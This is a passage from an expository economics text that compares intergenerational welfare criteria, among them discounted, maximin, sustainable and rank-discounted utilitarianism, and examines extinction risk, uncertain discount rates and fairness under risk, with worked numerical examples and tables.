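| 12,000 | 0.25 | 4,890 | 116 |
| 12,000 | 0.5 | 5,400 | 119 |
| 12,000 | 0.75 | 6,050 | 120 |

A discounted-utilitarian planner would end at 3,000 in every case. The starting stock matters under the criterion because a higher floor raises the plan's score in full today, while the loss from holding that floor begins only when the decline stops and is discounted from that date. A society with a larger forest reaches that date later, so the loss from a high floor reduces its plan's score by less. From a full forest with equal weights, the decline lasts about 120 generations.

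Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long also apply the criterion to an economy that produces 1.5 × k^0.3 from a capital stock of k, loses 10 percent of its capital each period and has a discount rate of 5 percent. The table gives consumption at the start and in the long run, with equal weights:

| Criterion | Starting with 2.4 units of capital | Starting with 7.2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 1.37, rising to 1.92 | 2.48, falling to 1.92 |
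| Mixed Bentham–Rawls | 1.60, rising to 1.92 | 2.46, falling to 1.93 |
| Maximin | 1.71 throughout | 1.99 throughout |

In the poor society, the mixed criterion spares the first generations most of the sacrifice that discounting would require. Their consumption stays at 1.60 for about five generations before rising. In the rich society, the criterion hardly helps later generations, who get 1.93 instead of 1.92 when they could have had 1.99.

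This is partly because Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long don't normalise the discounted sum, so equal weights give it more influence than the minimum. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a constant utility of 1 adds 20 to the sum and only 1 to the minimum, which gives the sum twenty times the influence.

In the first column, the gap between rich and poor generations shrinks from 0.55 to 0.32 under the mixed criterion, which is an instance of a general result. Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls' Just Savings Principle*, prove that inequality, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest consumption of any generation, is never larger under the mixed criterion than under discounted utilitarianism. The result holds if the planner is building up the stock, the best plan is unique, and the economy satisfies standard conditions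 such as diminishing returns. After the initial phase, the planner solves an ordinary discounted-utilitarian problem, so consumption approaches the same upper level under both criteria. The lowest consumption can't be lower under the mixed criterion, because that criterion gives it extra weight.

Figuieres and colleagues concede that this is a coarse measure, since it ignores everyone between the two extremes. In an example they solve exactly, a larger θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens the initial phase in which everyone consumes the same amount. They see this as a possible way to make Rawls's savings principle precise, because poor generations still save but don't have to make the heavy sacrifices he objected to.

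The mixed criterion has a more basic weakness, which larger weights don't fix. Its minimum term measures how badly off the worst-off are, but not how many generations share their position or when they live. Y and Z have the same minimum, and Z has the larger discounted sum, so a planner using this criterion ranks Z above Y for every θ below 1.

### Sustainable discounted utilitarianism

Asheim and Mitra (2010), in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth*, change the weight of the present instead of adding a second term. If the present generation is worse off than the future, the planner discounts in the usual way. If it is better off, the planner gives it no weight. The rule is recursive:

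Wₜ = min{(1 − β)uₜ + βWₜ₊₁, Wₜ₊₁}

Here Wₜ₊₁ is the value of the stream from generation t + 1 onwards, measured as the constant utility that would be equally good. If uₜ is below Wₜ₊₁, the first expression, which is the ordinary discounted sum, is smaller. If uₜ is above Wₜ₊₁, the second expression is smaller, and uₜ does not affect the value. The planner starts from a distant date, uses the ordinary discounted sum for everything after it, and works back to the present. The value of the infinite stream is the limit as the starting date moves further into the future.

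For Y, the future is worth 2 and generation 0 has only 0.5, so Y scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.25. For Z, the future is worth 0.5 and generation 0 has more, 3, so Z scores 0.5, as it would if generation 0 had 300.

The ethical idea behind the rule is a condition that Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2012), in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, call "Hammond Equity for the Future". Under this condition, a sacrifice by the present generation can't make the stream worse if it gives every later generation the same gain and leaves the present generation still better off than they are. For instance, 2, 1, 1, 1, … must be at least as good as Z. Discounted utilitarianism with a discount factor of 0.5 violates this condition because it gives Z a score of 1.75 and the other stream 1.5.

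A planner who accepts the condition can't accept all of Koopmans's premises for discounting. Asheim and colleagues single out his independence condition as the one to give up, at least as it applies to the trade-off between the present generation and the next. Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, offer an example of how it goes wrong. Consider these two choices:

- 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, … or 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, …
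- 1, 4, 2, 2, 2, … or 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, …

In both choices, generation 0 can give up 1 unit so that generation 1 gains 2. Independence requires the same answer in both, because the options within each choice differ only in what generations 0 and 1 get. But in the first choice the gain goes to people who would otherwise be among the poorest, and in the second it makes one generation much richer than everyone else. We might well approve of the first sacrifice and not the second. With a discount factor of 0.6, only the first sacrifice is an improvement under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, while both are improvements under ordinary discounting.

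In the √k economy, this criterion leads to the same plans as the Calvo criterion. A poor society grows if the planner is patient enough, and a rich one maintains its stock. If the rich society ran its stock down, early generations would gain, but their gain wouldn't count because they would be better off than the later generations who lost.

In Solow's economy with an exhaustible resource, the planner lets consumption rise for a time if capital is productive enough at the start. As the resource becomes scarcer, the return on investment falls. When the long-run return no longer makes up for the planner's impatience, consumption stops growing and stays constant forever. If the return is too low at the start, consumption is constant throughout.

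The criterion can require large sacrifices from a well-off present generation. Suppose generation 0 has 100, generation 1 has 1 and everyone later has 2. The planner would reduce generation 0 from 100 to 2 to raise generation 1 from 1 to 1.01. If the future is bound to be worse off than the present, the planner also has no reason to prevent pure waste today, because anything generation 0 has above the future level does not affect the score.

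### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

Sustainable discounted utilitarianism still gives people different weights because of when they live. With a discount factor of 0.5, the stream 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … scores 1.75, but swapping the first two generations raises its score to 2. Zuber and Asheim avoid this by discounting according to rank. The planner sorts the stream from worst-off to best-off and then discounts along the sorted list:

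W = (1 − β)(u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …)

where u₍₁₎ is the utility of the worst-off generation, u₍₂₎ that of the next worst-off, and so on. Both orders of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, … now score 1.75.

Some infinite streams cannot be sorted. In Z, infinitely many generations have 0.5, so generation 0, with its 3, would never get a place in the list. Zuber and Asheim treat anyone above the lim inf as if they were at that level, so Z scores the same as a constant stream of 0.5. In streams where infinitely many generations are below the lim inf, the planner sorts those generations and ignores everyone else.

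Rank-discounting and ordinary discounting agree on rising streams, since these are already in sorted order, but for different reasons. A rank-discounting planner gives early generations more weight because they are poorer, and would do the same for poor generations at any other date. A lower β means greater aversion to inequality, and as β approaches zero, the criterion approaches maximin.

This changes the usual argument about discount rates. Zuber and Asheim derive a version of the Ramsey rule in which the consumption discount rate for a given year is approximately

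r ≈ δ × (change in rank per year) + ηg

When consumption rises every year, rank rises by one each year, so the formula reduces to the Ramsey rule. A planner who cares more about equality then has a higher discount rate. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, Nordhaus's values (δ of 1.5 percent and η of 2) give a discount rate of 5.5 percent, and Stern's (δ of 0.1 percent and η of 1) give 2.1 percent.

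Now suppose that climate damage makes consumption fall by 1 percent a year for a century, and that consumption then immediately recovers to more than its original level. Rank falls by one each year during the decline, so the rank-discounting planner with Nordhaus's values has a discount rate of minus 3.5 percent, compared with minus 0.9 percent for a conventional planner with Stern's values. The rank-discounting planner therefore favours stronger climate action than the conventional planner, although it favoured a more gradual policy when the future was rich.

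In the √k economy and in Solow's economy, rank-discounting and sustainable discounting lead to the same plans, because in both economies the best plan never makes a generation worse off than an earlier one. The plans can differ when saving destroys value, as when stored food rots. A rank-discounting planner may then let the present generation eat more than some later generation will have, because the present generation still counts as long as its well-being is below the long-run level.

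Rank-discounting satisfies anonymity even for infinite reshufflings, and so it has to violate Pareto somewhere. It respects strong Pareto among streams that have a sorted version. Outside that group the failure can be severe, as in this example from Zuber and Asheim:

1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 4/5, …

1/4, 1/3, 1/5, 2/3, 1/6, 3/4, …

Every generation is better off in the first stream. But the two streams contain the same numbers in a different order, so the planner must rank them as equal. In both, utility keeps returning to levels near zero, and the criterion scores each the same as a stream that is zero throughout.

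### The three streams under each criterion

The table gives the scores of X, Y and Z with a discount factor of 0.5, normalised sums, and equal weights on the two parts of the mixed criteria.

| Criterion | X | Y | Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utilitarianism | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 | Z, Y, X |
| Maximin | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | X, then Y and Z tied |
| Chichilnisky | 1.00 | 1.625 | 1.125 | Y, Z, X |
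| Mixed Bentham–Rawls | 1.00 | 0.875 | 1.125 | Z, X, Y |
| Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | Y, X, Z |
| Rank-discounted utilitarianism | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.50 | Y, X, Z |

Only the last two criteria allow the growth in Y and reject the decline in Z. In Y, the worst-off generation has the largest weight, but a large enough gain to the others can still outweigh its loss, which is impossible under maximin. In Z, generation 0 has no weight, so nothing offsets the losses of later generations.

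A Chichilnisky planner would also produce the ranking Y, X, Z if γ were above 0.6. But whatever γ is, a large enough payoff to generation 0 will make Z better than X again, while under the last two criteria no payoff is large enough.

### Testing the criteria in three economies

Three streams are a small sample, and they don't come from any particular economy. Asheim (2016), in *Sustainable growth*, makes a more systematic comparison. He thinks we should judge a criterion by whether it leads to acceptable choices across all the economies a planner might face. He first adjusts the criteria so that they all recommend the same growth rate in one economy, then keeps those settings and changes the economy.

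Suppose that capital in the constant-returns model earns 5 percent and that growth of 2 percent seems right. An undiscounted planner would choose that growth rate if η were 2.46. A planner who discounts at 1 percent would choose it if η were 1.96, and so would planners who use the Chichilnisky, Calvo, sustainable or rank-discounted criteria. The shared growth rate is therefore no evidence that one criterion is better than another.

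If capital earns only 0.5 percent, the criteria give different results. The undiscounted planner slows growth to 0.2 percent a year, while the discounted-utilitarian planner lets consumption shrink towards zero by 0.3 percent a year. Consumption stays constant under the sustainable, rank-discounted and Calvo criteria, and there is no best plan under the Chichilnisky criterion.

Asheim also includes a criterion from John Roemer and his co-authors, which would make the present generation as well off as possible provided that welfare grows at a fixed rate forever. Roemer argues that people may give up their own claim to live as well as their descendants, but not their descendants' claim to live as well as they do. When capital earns 0.5 percent, permanent growth of 2 percent is impossible, so this criterion gives no usable answer.

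Asheim asks whether each criterion has four properties. It should select a single plan that the planner will stick to (he calls this effective), and the plan should not waste anything. It should be flexible, meaning that the growth rate responds to the economy's circumstances. And it should be sustainable, in the sense that the present generation doesn't leave later ones worse off than itself. The results are:

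| Criterion | Constant returns | One-sector economy with diminishing returns | Economy with an exhaustible resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed growth rate | Inflexible, and fails if capital earns too little | No feasible plan | No feasible plan |
| Undiscounted sum | Passes | Passes only if capital is important enough in production | Passes only if capital is important enough and the resource unimportant enough |
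| Discounted utilitarianism | Unsustainable if capital earns too little | Unsustainable if the society starts rich | Always unsustainable |
| Chichilnisky | No best plan if capital earns too little | No best plan | No best plan |
| Sustainable discounted, rank-discounted and Calvo | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The undiscounted sum fails because its planner may save too much. In an economy that produces kᵃ and whose capital never wears out, following the planner's period-by-period rule means saving 1/η of output forever. If η is 1/a or less, the society accumulates capital that it never consumes, and no plan is best. For a best plan to exist, η would have to be above 3.3 when a is 0.3, and above 4.5 in Solow's economy with exponents 0.3 and 0.1. The η of 2.46 that gave sensible growth in the first economy is too low for either of these.

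Asheim did not test the mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion, but it would fail on sustainability in the one-sector economy. For example, in Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long's rich society, the first generation consumes 2.46 while its distant descendants consume 1.93.

The test favors the three successful criteria, because they were designed to deliver something close to its fourth property, a ban on leaving the future worse off. Someone who thinks that a very rich generation may sometimes let living standards slip a little would not require that property. In the resource economy, a planner using the Calvo criterion may have no plan that later generations would want to keep. The criterion passes only because Asheim models the generations as playing a game like the one he and Ekeland used for the Chichilnisky criterion.

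Sustainable discounting, rank-discounting and the Calvo criterion lead to the same path in each of the three economies Asheim considers, so the test can't be used to choose between them. He thinks sustainable discounting and the Calvo criterion come closest to Roemer's idea that people willingly make sacrifices for their descendants, while rank-discounting expresses a dislike of inequality. All three economies have a constant population and no risk, and he expects the criteria may perform differently once population changes or the future is uncertain.

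## The same objectives under uncertainty

Even a planner with no pure time preference has a reason to give later generations less weight, because they may never exist. Suppose humanity has the same small probability p of dying out each year, and the planner maximizes the expected sum of utilities. People in year t get their utility only if humanity survives that long, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵗ. The expected sum is therefore

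u₀ + (1 − p)u₁ + (1 − p)²u₂ + …

This is discounted utilitarianism with a discount factor of 1 − p. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, utility 1,000 years from now has a weight of 0.37.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

In *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre consider the risk of extinction the most solid justification for discounting utility, but they point out that it supports only very low rates. Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year implies about a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century. Read the same way, Nordhaus's 1.5 percent would imply 78 percent, and the 1 percent for catastrophic risk in the UK's old discount rate would imply 63 percent. The UK figure therefore makes sense only if it covers much more than extinction.

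In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) derive the same weights from a requirement of equal treatment. They start from a version of the original position in which the planner has an equal chance of becoming each person and maximizes expected utility. This is impossible with infinitely many people, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one.

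They therefore require equal chances only on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. If σₜ is the probability that humanity survives until date t, the probability of becoming any particular member of generation t is

μ = ν × σₜ

where ν is the same for everyone. These probabilities can add up to 1 only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a constant population and a risk of 0.1 percent a year, it is finite, and the planner has a 63 percent chance of becoming someone born in the next 1,000 years. If the population grew by 0.2 percent a year forever, it would be infinite and the argument would fail. The argument also needs upper and lower bounds on utility, and a utility of zero for people who never exist.

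Under these conditions the planner has a complete and continuous ranking, which the impossibility theorems seemed to rule out for anyone who treats generations equally. However, the planner must accept a weaker form of equality. Two people who would be interchangeable under finite anonymity now have different weights if one of them is less likely to be born.

The result is still a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense. Chichilnisky and colleagues respond by allowing some probability that humanity never dies out. If the planner judges that case by the long-run level of utility, the expected value takes the form of the Chichilnisky criterion, with γ as the probability of surviving forever. This gives γ a meaning it otherwise lacks, but it doesn't explain why the early generations of an endless history should get no weight.

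The argument covers only hazards that nobody can influence, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the brightening of the sun. A planner who can change a hazard can't treat it as a fixed discount rate, and this may apply to extinction risk from AI. If utility is a constant 1 a year and the annual risk of extinction is p, the expected sum of utility is 1/p, so halving the risk from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent doubles the sum from 1,000 to 2,000.

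Extinction discounting also assumes that the planner is risk-neutral about total utility. Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges (2018), in *A Thought Experiment on Sustainable Management of the Earth System*, propose a simple form of caution in which the planner imagines drawing two possible histories at random and scores a plan by the expected value of the worse one. If utility is never negative, the worse history is the shorter one, so year t counts only if both histories last that long. This caution makes the planner discount about twice as fast, so the weight on utility in 1,000 years falls from 0.37 to 0.14.

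### When the discount rate itself is uncertain

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner who doesn't know the right discount rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. At 1 percent, a pound in 200 years is worth about 14p today, and at 7 percent it is worth almost nothing. The average of these two values is just under 7p, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.35 percent. At 4 percent, the average of the two rates, the pound would be worth 0.04p.

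The effective rate falls with the time horizon because, at the higher rate, distant benefits soon have almost no present value, so the average present value depends almost entirely on the lower rate. This requires whichever rate applies to stay in force permanently. If the rate were drawn independently each year, with equal odds of 1 or 7 percent, the effective rate would be 3.9 percent at every horizon.

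Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that the planner could just as well compare values at the future date. A pound invested for 200 years grows to about £7 at 1 percent and about £753,000 at 7 percent. The average is about £376,000, which corresponds to a rate of 6.6 percent. The two calculations use the same odds and give opposite advice:

| Years from now | Effective rate from averaging present values | Effective rate from averaging future values |
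|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| 200 | 1.35% | 6.6% |

Gollier and Weitzman settled the disagreement together in 2010. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that an extra pound is worth more to people in some circumstances than in others. If the planner corrects for this, and people adjust their saving to the rate they face, the two methods agree. The effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible rate, as Weitzman had argued, but the planner can't calculate it from the raw probabilities alone.

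The problem doesn't arise when the uncertain rate is the risk of extinction, because the weight on a future year is the probability of surviving until that year. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of surviving for 1,000 years is then 18 percent, the same as with a constant risk of 0.17 percent a year. A planner who survives 1,000 years has good evidence that the risk is 0.1 percent.

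As Heitzig and colleagues mention, an unknown hazard can justify hyperbolic discounting, in which year t has the weight 1/(1 + κt). This is the exact probability of survival if the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean κ. With a mean of 0.1 percent a year, utility in 10,000 years has a weight of 0.09, compared with 0.00005 if the planner knew the risk was exactly 0.1 percent. But the hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that they add up to infinity. Uncertainty about the hazard can therefore bring back the infinite sums that the risk of extinction was supposed to remove, and the lottery over people that Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern need then no longer exists.

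### The order of minimum and expectation

A planner that adds up utilities gets the same answer whether it first sums over generations or first averages over possible outcomes. For a maximin planner, the order matters. It can find the worst-off generation's utility in each outcome and average those minimums, or it can calculate each generation's expected utility and take the lowest. It can also combine maximin with the worst-case rule and look at the worst-off generation in the worst outcome.

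Heitzig and colleagues use four lotteries over two generations that show the difference. In all four, the average expected utility is 0.5.

| Lottery | Expected minimum | Lowest expected utility | Worst case over both | Heitzig and colleagues' combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: both generations get 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared luck: a coin decides whether both get 0 or both get 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
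| Opposite luck: a coin decides which one gets 1 and which gets 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Fixed loser: the first gets 0 and the second gets 1 for certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 |

Opposite luck is no better than a fixed loser under the expected minimum, because some generation gets 0 either way. If options are ranked by the lowest expected utility instead, opposite luck is as good as the steady lottery, because each generation has an even chance of getting 1. The worst case over both separates only the steady lottery from the other options.

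The combined score in the last column distinguishes all four. Heitzig and colleagues wanted it to penalize risk, inequality between generations, and unfairness, meaning that one generation never had a chance. They use a softened minimum, which is the lowest of a few generations or outcomes drawn at random. One component score penalizes inequality and risk to society as a whole, and the other penalizes unfairness and risk to each generation. The combined score is the product of the two divided by the plain average. The ranking depends on the number of draws used for each purpose, and they chose these numbers so that shared luck would rank above opposite luck.

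Over a long future, the expected minimum tends towards the worst case. Suppose each generation independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming destitute. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent over 100 generations and 99 percent over 500. With infinitely many generations, it is certain, even if the risk is only 0.1 percent. A planner who maximizes the expected minimum then has no reason to reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but one who maximizes the lowest expected utility does, because a smaller risk raises every generation's expected utility.

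### Saving for an uncertain future

Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, extended maximin to risk and showed that the planner saves at least as much as under certainty. The √k economy offers an illustration. People start with a stock of 4, and from the next period on, output will be either 10 percent higher or 10 percent lower than √k, permanently and with equal odds. Once people know which, the planner keeps the stock constant. Without the risk, the planner would leave a stock of 4 and everyone would consume 1.80. With the risk, and with utility equal to consumption, the plans are:

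| What the planner maximizes | Stock left by period 0 | Consumption in period 0 | Later consumption, good technology | Later consumption, bad technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected minimum | 3.84 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.57 |
| Lowest expected utility | 4.00 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Worst case over both | 4.17 | 1.63 | 2.04 | 1.63 |

A planner who maximizes the lowest expected utility saves the same as before, or slightly more if marginal utility falls as people get richer. A planner who looks only at the worst case saves more, to protect people who may inherit bad technology. Both saving decisions are consistent with Calvo's result.

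But a planner who maximizes the expected minimum saves less than under certainty. If the technology turns out well, the people in period 0 are the worst off, and each extra unit they consume raises the minimum by one unit. If it turns out badly, consuming that extra unit lowers consumption in each later period by less than 0.2. Calvo's result therefore can't hold for every way of applying maximin to risk.

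This extra saving is a precaution and does not lead to lasting growth. In the table, even the most cautious planner raises the stock once, by 0.17, and then stops. According to Ha-Huy and Nguyen, Calvo found that an economy that starts with little capital stays that way forever, so the poverty trap persists under risk.

### Sustainability as an obligation under risk

A planner can let each generation pursue its own welfare within limits, instead of choosing an objective that makes generations equal. Woodward (1999), in *Sustainability as Intergenerational Fairness*, proposes that no generation may expect to be better off than a later one. He counts people's concern for their descendants as part of their welfare, as the Calvo criterion does. He also proves that if each generation treats the next one fairly, all later generations are treated fairly too, so a generation only needs to check its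 effect on the next one.

Under risk, this obligation requires people to plan for growth. Suppose that people in the √k economy care only about their own consumption, and that a single shock in the next period will either destroy 2 units of capital or add 2. If the people in period 0 consume 1.80 and leave a stock of 4, their successors can sustain either 1.31 or 2.15. The average is 1.73, which is less than 1.80, because losing 2 units lowers sustainable consumption by more than gaining 2 raises it. To meet their obligation, the people in period 0 must consume 1.74 and leave 4.06.

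The same reasoning changes the accounting test for sustainability. Keeping the value of a society's assets constant is no longer enough, and Woodward concludes that planners have to aim to increase it. Cairns and Long (2006), in *Maximin*, derive a form of Hartwick's rule that allows for uncertainty.

In Woodward's simulations of a renewable resource without risk, a fair policy holds the stock constant if it starts anywhere between 1.25 and 1.40. With random shocks, the stock drifts upwards, averaging 1.41 in period 10 and 1.64 in period 50 across 20 simulated paths. A stock of 1.40 already gives the largest sustainable harvest, so the obligation to be fair eventually makes people protect a surplus that helps nobody.

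This waste disappears if people have some way to make all later generations better off, however large a sacrifice it requires. When Woodward adds productive capital to the model, people meet their obligation by accumulating capital, and they manage the resource almost exactly as they would without the obligation.

The economist Richard Howarth objects to averaging over possible successors. Today's choices and later shocks together determine who will live, so the average combines different groups of people, which he calls "logically distinct state-contingent generations". People who inherit a damaged economy gain nothing from the good fortune of others who might have existed instead. On this view, the planner has to treat the next generation fairly in every outcome.

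In the example, the people in period 0 would then have to consume only 1.42 and leave 4.38, so that their successors could sustain 1.42 after a loss and 2.21 after a gain. Woodward replies that such a rule is likely to be unfair to the present generation, which can expect its successors to be better off. In some economies, no plan would satisfy the rule. His reply is a good objection to a rule that ignores probabilities entirely, but it doesn't address Howarth's point about who bears the loss.

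### Floors that hold in every scenario

Viability theory has a version of this stricter rule. *On the set of robust sustainable thresholds for uncertain control systems* defines a floor as robust only if a single sequence of decisions, fixed in advance, keeps the system above it in every scenario. A society with few robust floors from its current state is vulnerable, even if it looks safe in the most likely scenario.

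A robust floor can be lower than the floor a planner could guarantee in each scenario separately. Suppose a field of rice yields 3 in a wet climate and 1 in a dry one, while a field of millet yields 1 in a wet climate and 3 in a dry one. A planner who knew the climate could guarantee 3 either way. A planner who doesn't know it can guarantee at most 2, by planting half the field with each crop. The planner may be able to guarantee more if some decisions can wait for news than if all of them must be made in advance.

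Adding one extreme scenario to the set can lower the floor, no matter how unlikely that scenario is. The planner could instead require the floor to hold with a probability of, say, 95 percent, but this becomes hard to satisfy over a long future. If each generation independently has a 0.1 percent chance of falling below the floor, the probability that none does stays above 95 percent for only 51 generations.

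### Maximin when humanity may die out

Llavador and colleagues apply maximin to the people who actually live. If humanity dies out after generation t, their planner values that history at the utility of its worst-off generation. With an extinction risk of p per generation, the planner maximizes the expected minimum:

p × Σ (1 − p)ᵗ × min(u₀, u₁, …, uₜ)

If utility falls from each generation to the next, the lowest utility up to generation t is uₜ, and the formula becomes a discounted sum multiplied by a constant. A maximin planner and a utilitarian therefore choose the same plan whenever falling utility is best under both objectives.

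This happens with the cake that neither grows nor spoils. If the extinction risk is 10 percent per generation and utility is the square root of consumption, both planners choose the plan that a discount factor of 0.9 gives, in which each generation eats 19 percent of what is left. Without the risk, maximin could not rank the plans, because the minimum over an infinite future is zero under all of them.

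If marginal utility stays finite at zero consumption, both planners leave nothing for sufficiently distant generations. With a utility of ln(1 + 10c) and the same extinction risk, the first eleven generations share the cake and any later ones get nothing. Maximin usually protects whoever would be worst off, but here it gives these later generations no such protection because they are unlikely to exist.

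A productive economy can reverse this. Suppose capital earns 5 percent in the constant-returns model and the planner considers letting generation 0 consume one unit more. Everyone later would then have to consume 0.05 less. Weighted by the chance of survival, the gain is 1 and the total loss is

0.05 × (1 − p)/p

At an extinction risk of 0.1 percent per period, the loss is about 50, so the planner keeps consumption constant. The planner would let consumption decline only if the risk were above 4.8 percent. Below that, the risk does not change the plan.

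Llavador and colleagues prove that in an economy with capital and education, a maximin planner facing a risk of extinction chooses the same constant level of utility as it would if humanity were certain to survive, as long as skilled labour can reproduce itself fast enough to outweigh that risk. They prove this only for economies that start with a particular ratio of capital to skill, and conjecture that it holds for others. The condition on skilled labour looks easy to meet. If 5 percent of the workforce can educate the next generation, humanity needs only a better than 5 percent chance of surviving from one generation to the next.

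The result also covers what they call an extended Rawlsian planner, who gives longer histories more credit by multiplying the minimum by a factor that rises with the number of generations. They introduced this version because ordinary maximin ranks a history of four equally well-off generations above the same history with a fifth generation that is slightly worse off, as if it would be better for the last people not to exist. If the planner could influence the extinction risk, the added factor would create another problem, because a long enough history of very poor people could outrank a shorter one of rich people.

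In the same productive economies, the discounted utilitarian sum is infinite. Llavador and colleagues show that a planner who ranks growth paths by the overtaking criterion would favour ever faster growth and leave the first generations with almost nothing. They find constant utility much more appealing. But the contrast depends heavily on their utility function, which doubles when consumption and leisure both double, so gains matter as much to the rich as to the poor.

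If an economy has plenty of capital relative to skilled labour, and education is too unproductive to outweigh the extinction risk, the two planners agree again, and utility falls from each generation to the next under both.

### Fairness before and after the risk resolves

Expected utilitarianism ranks all four lotteries in the earlier table as equal. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that opposite luck is better than a fixed loser, because it gives both people a fair chance before the coin is tossed. John Broome later argued that shared luck is better than opposite luck, because although both lotteries offer everyone the same chances, shared luck leaves people equal whichever way the coin lands.

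Neither simple form of maximin captures both concerns. Maximizing the lowest expected utility addresses Diamond's concern but ranks shared luck and opposite luck equally. Maximizing the expected value of the lowest utility addresses Broome's concern but ranks opposite luck and a fixed loser equally.

Piacquadio (2014), in *Fair Intergenerational Utilitarianism*, argues that the timing of decisions can bring the two concerns together. Suppose generation 0 gets 2, and a coin toss then determines the technology that generations 1 and 2 will have. Under one plan, generations 1 and 2 get either 4 and 0 or 0 and 4. Under the other, both get 4 or both get 0. Each generation has the same chances under both plans. But the coin has already landed when the planner decides how much generation 1 should save. A planner who then gives one generation 4 and the other 0 can't defend this by pointing to an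 outcome that is no longer possible.

He therefore requires the planner to be fair at every decision, given what people know by then. The present generation's consumption should be exactly as good as the lottery each later generation faces. Together with a ban on waste, this requirement defines a "fair prospect", a list of what each generation would receive in every possible history. If the technology example is extended to an unlimited horizon and the planner is risk-neutral, the fair prospect gives consumption of 1.80 in period 0 and either 2.00 or 1.60 in later periods.

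Piacquadio then measures each person's consumption as a proportion of their fair share. A planner who is extremely averse to both risk and inequality maximizes the lowest proportion, which is a form of maximin. By this measure, someone who gets 1.60 with bad technology is no worse off than someone who gets 2.00 with good technology.

Greater risk aversion also gives the future more weight. A planner who looks only at the worst case would set the fair shares at 1.63 for period 0 and either 2.04 or 1.63 for later periods. Piacquadio's formula weights each generation by its average fair share, so later generations would count for about an eighth more than the generation in period 0, before any pure time preference.

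Piacquadio sees his criterion as better at handling unlikely catastrophes than a discounted sum of expected utilities. In such a sum, a tiny chance of extreme poverty can outweigh everything else, because marginal utility becomes enormous when people have almost nothing. Under his criterion, people who would take a lot of resources to help have a small fair share, so their poverty doesn't force extreme sacrifices on everyone else. But this also means that people in the worst histories have the weakest claims because they are the hardest to help, which anyone drawn to maximin by concern for the worst-off may find hard to accept.

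Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, think the dispute between Diamond and Broome does not arise for future generations, because nobody in those generations is alive to face the coin toss. They therefore treat the person who would live after heads and the person who would live after tails as two different people, each with a 50 percent probability of existing.

This makes shared luck, opposite luck and a fixed loser equally good, because in each the expected number of people is one at a utility of 0 and one at a utility of 1. The approach is a strong reply to Diamond, because his complaint needs someone who exists beforehand and could have had a chance. It is a weaker reply to Broome, because one generation is worse off than the other after opposite luck but not after shared luck. Asheim and Zuber treat inequality between people in different possible histories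 the same as inequality between people who actually live.

Their criterion extends rank-discounted utilitarianism. The planner still sorts people from worst-off to best-off, but each person adds their probability of existing to the rank, instead of adding one. A hundred generations that each have a 1 percent chance of destitution therefore count the same as ninety-nine comfortable generations and one certain to be destitute. Unlike the worst-case rule, this criterion lets the planner weigh a remote disaster by its probability. It also gives the planner a reason to make the disaster less likely, which the expected minimum over an endless future does not.

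## Irreversible choices by a single planner

A society that saves too little in one generation can usually save more in the next, but some choices can't be corrected later. Heitzig and colleagues built a thought experiment around one such choice. A small tribe lives on a remote island and eats the fruit of a single tree. Any storm could blow the tree down, and the tribe would then have to live on grass forever. The only way to avoid this is to build a boat from the trunk and sail to a rich, empty land. The crossing takes so long that one whole generation would live and suffer aboard, and only its descendants would see the new land.

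The formal version has four states:

| State | Welfare | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| L, the island with its tree | 1 | Depends on the choice between A (stay) and B (leave) |
| T, the island without its tree | 0 | T forever |
| P, the passage | 0 | S |
| S, the new land | 1 | S forever |

If the people in L choose A, the next generation is in L again with probability q and otherwise in T. If they choose B, the next generation is in P for certain. The planner knows all this, including q, and has a choice only in L. T is a bad lock-in and S is a good one.

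If q is 0.95, a tribe that always stays keeps its tree for 20 generations on average. The tree will fall eventually, because the chance that it survives every storm is zero.

### What a discounting planner does

Suppose the planner compares two plans, leaving at once and staying for as long as the tree stands. Leaving gives the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, with a discounted sum of

1 + β² + β³ + … = (1 − β + β²)/(1 − β)

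If the tribe stays, generation t still has the tree with probability qᵗ. The expected discounted sum is

1 + qβ + q²β² + … = 1/(1 − qβ)

Leaving is therefore better when

(1 − β + β²)(1 − qβ) > 1 − β

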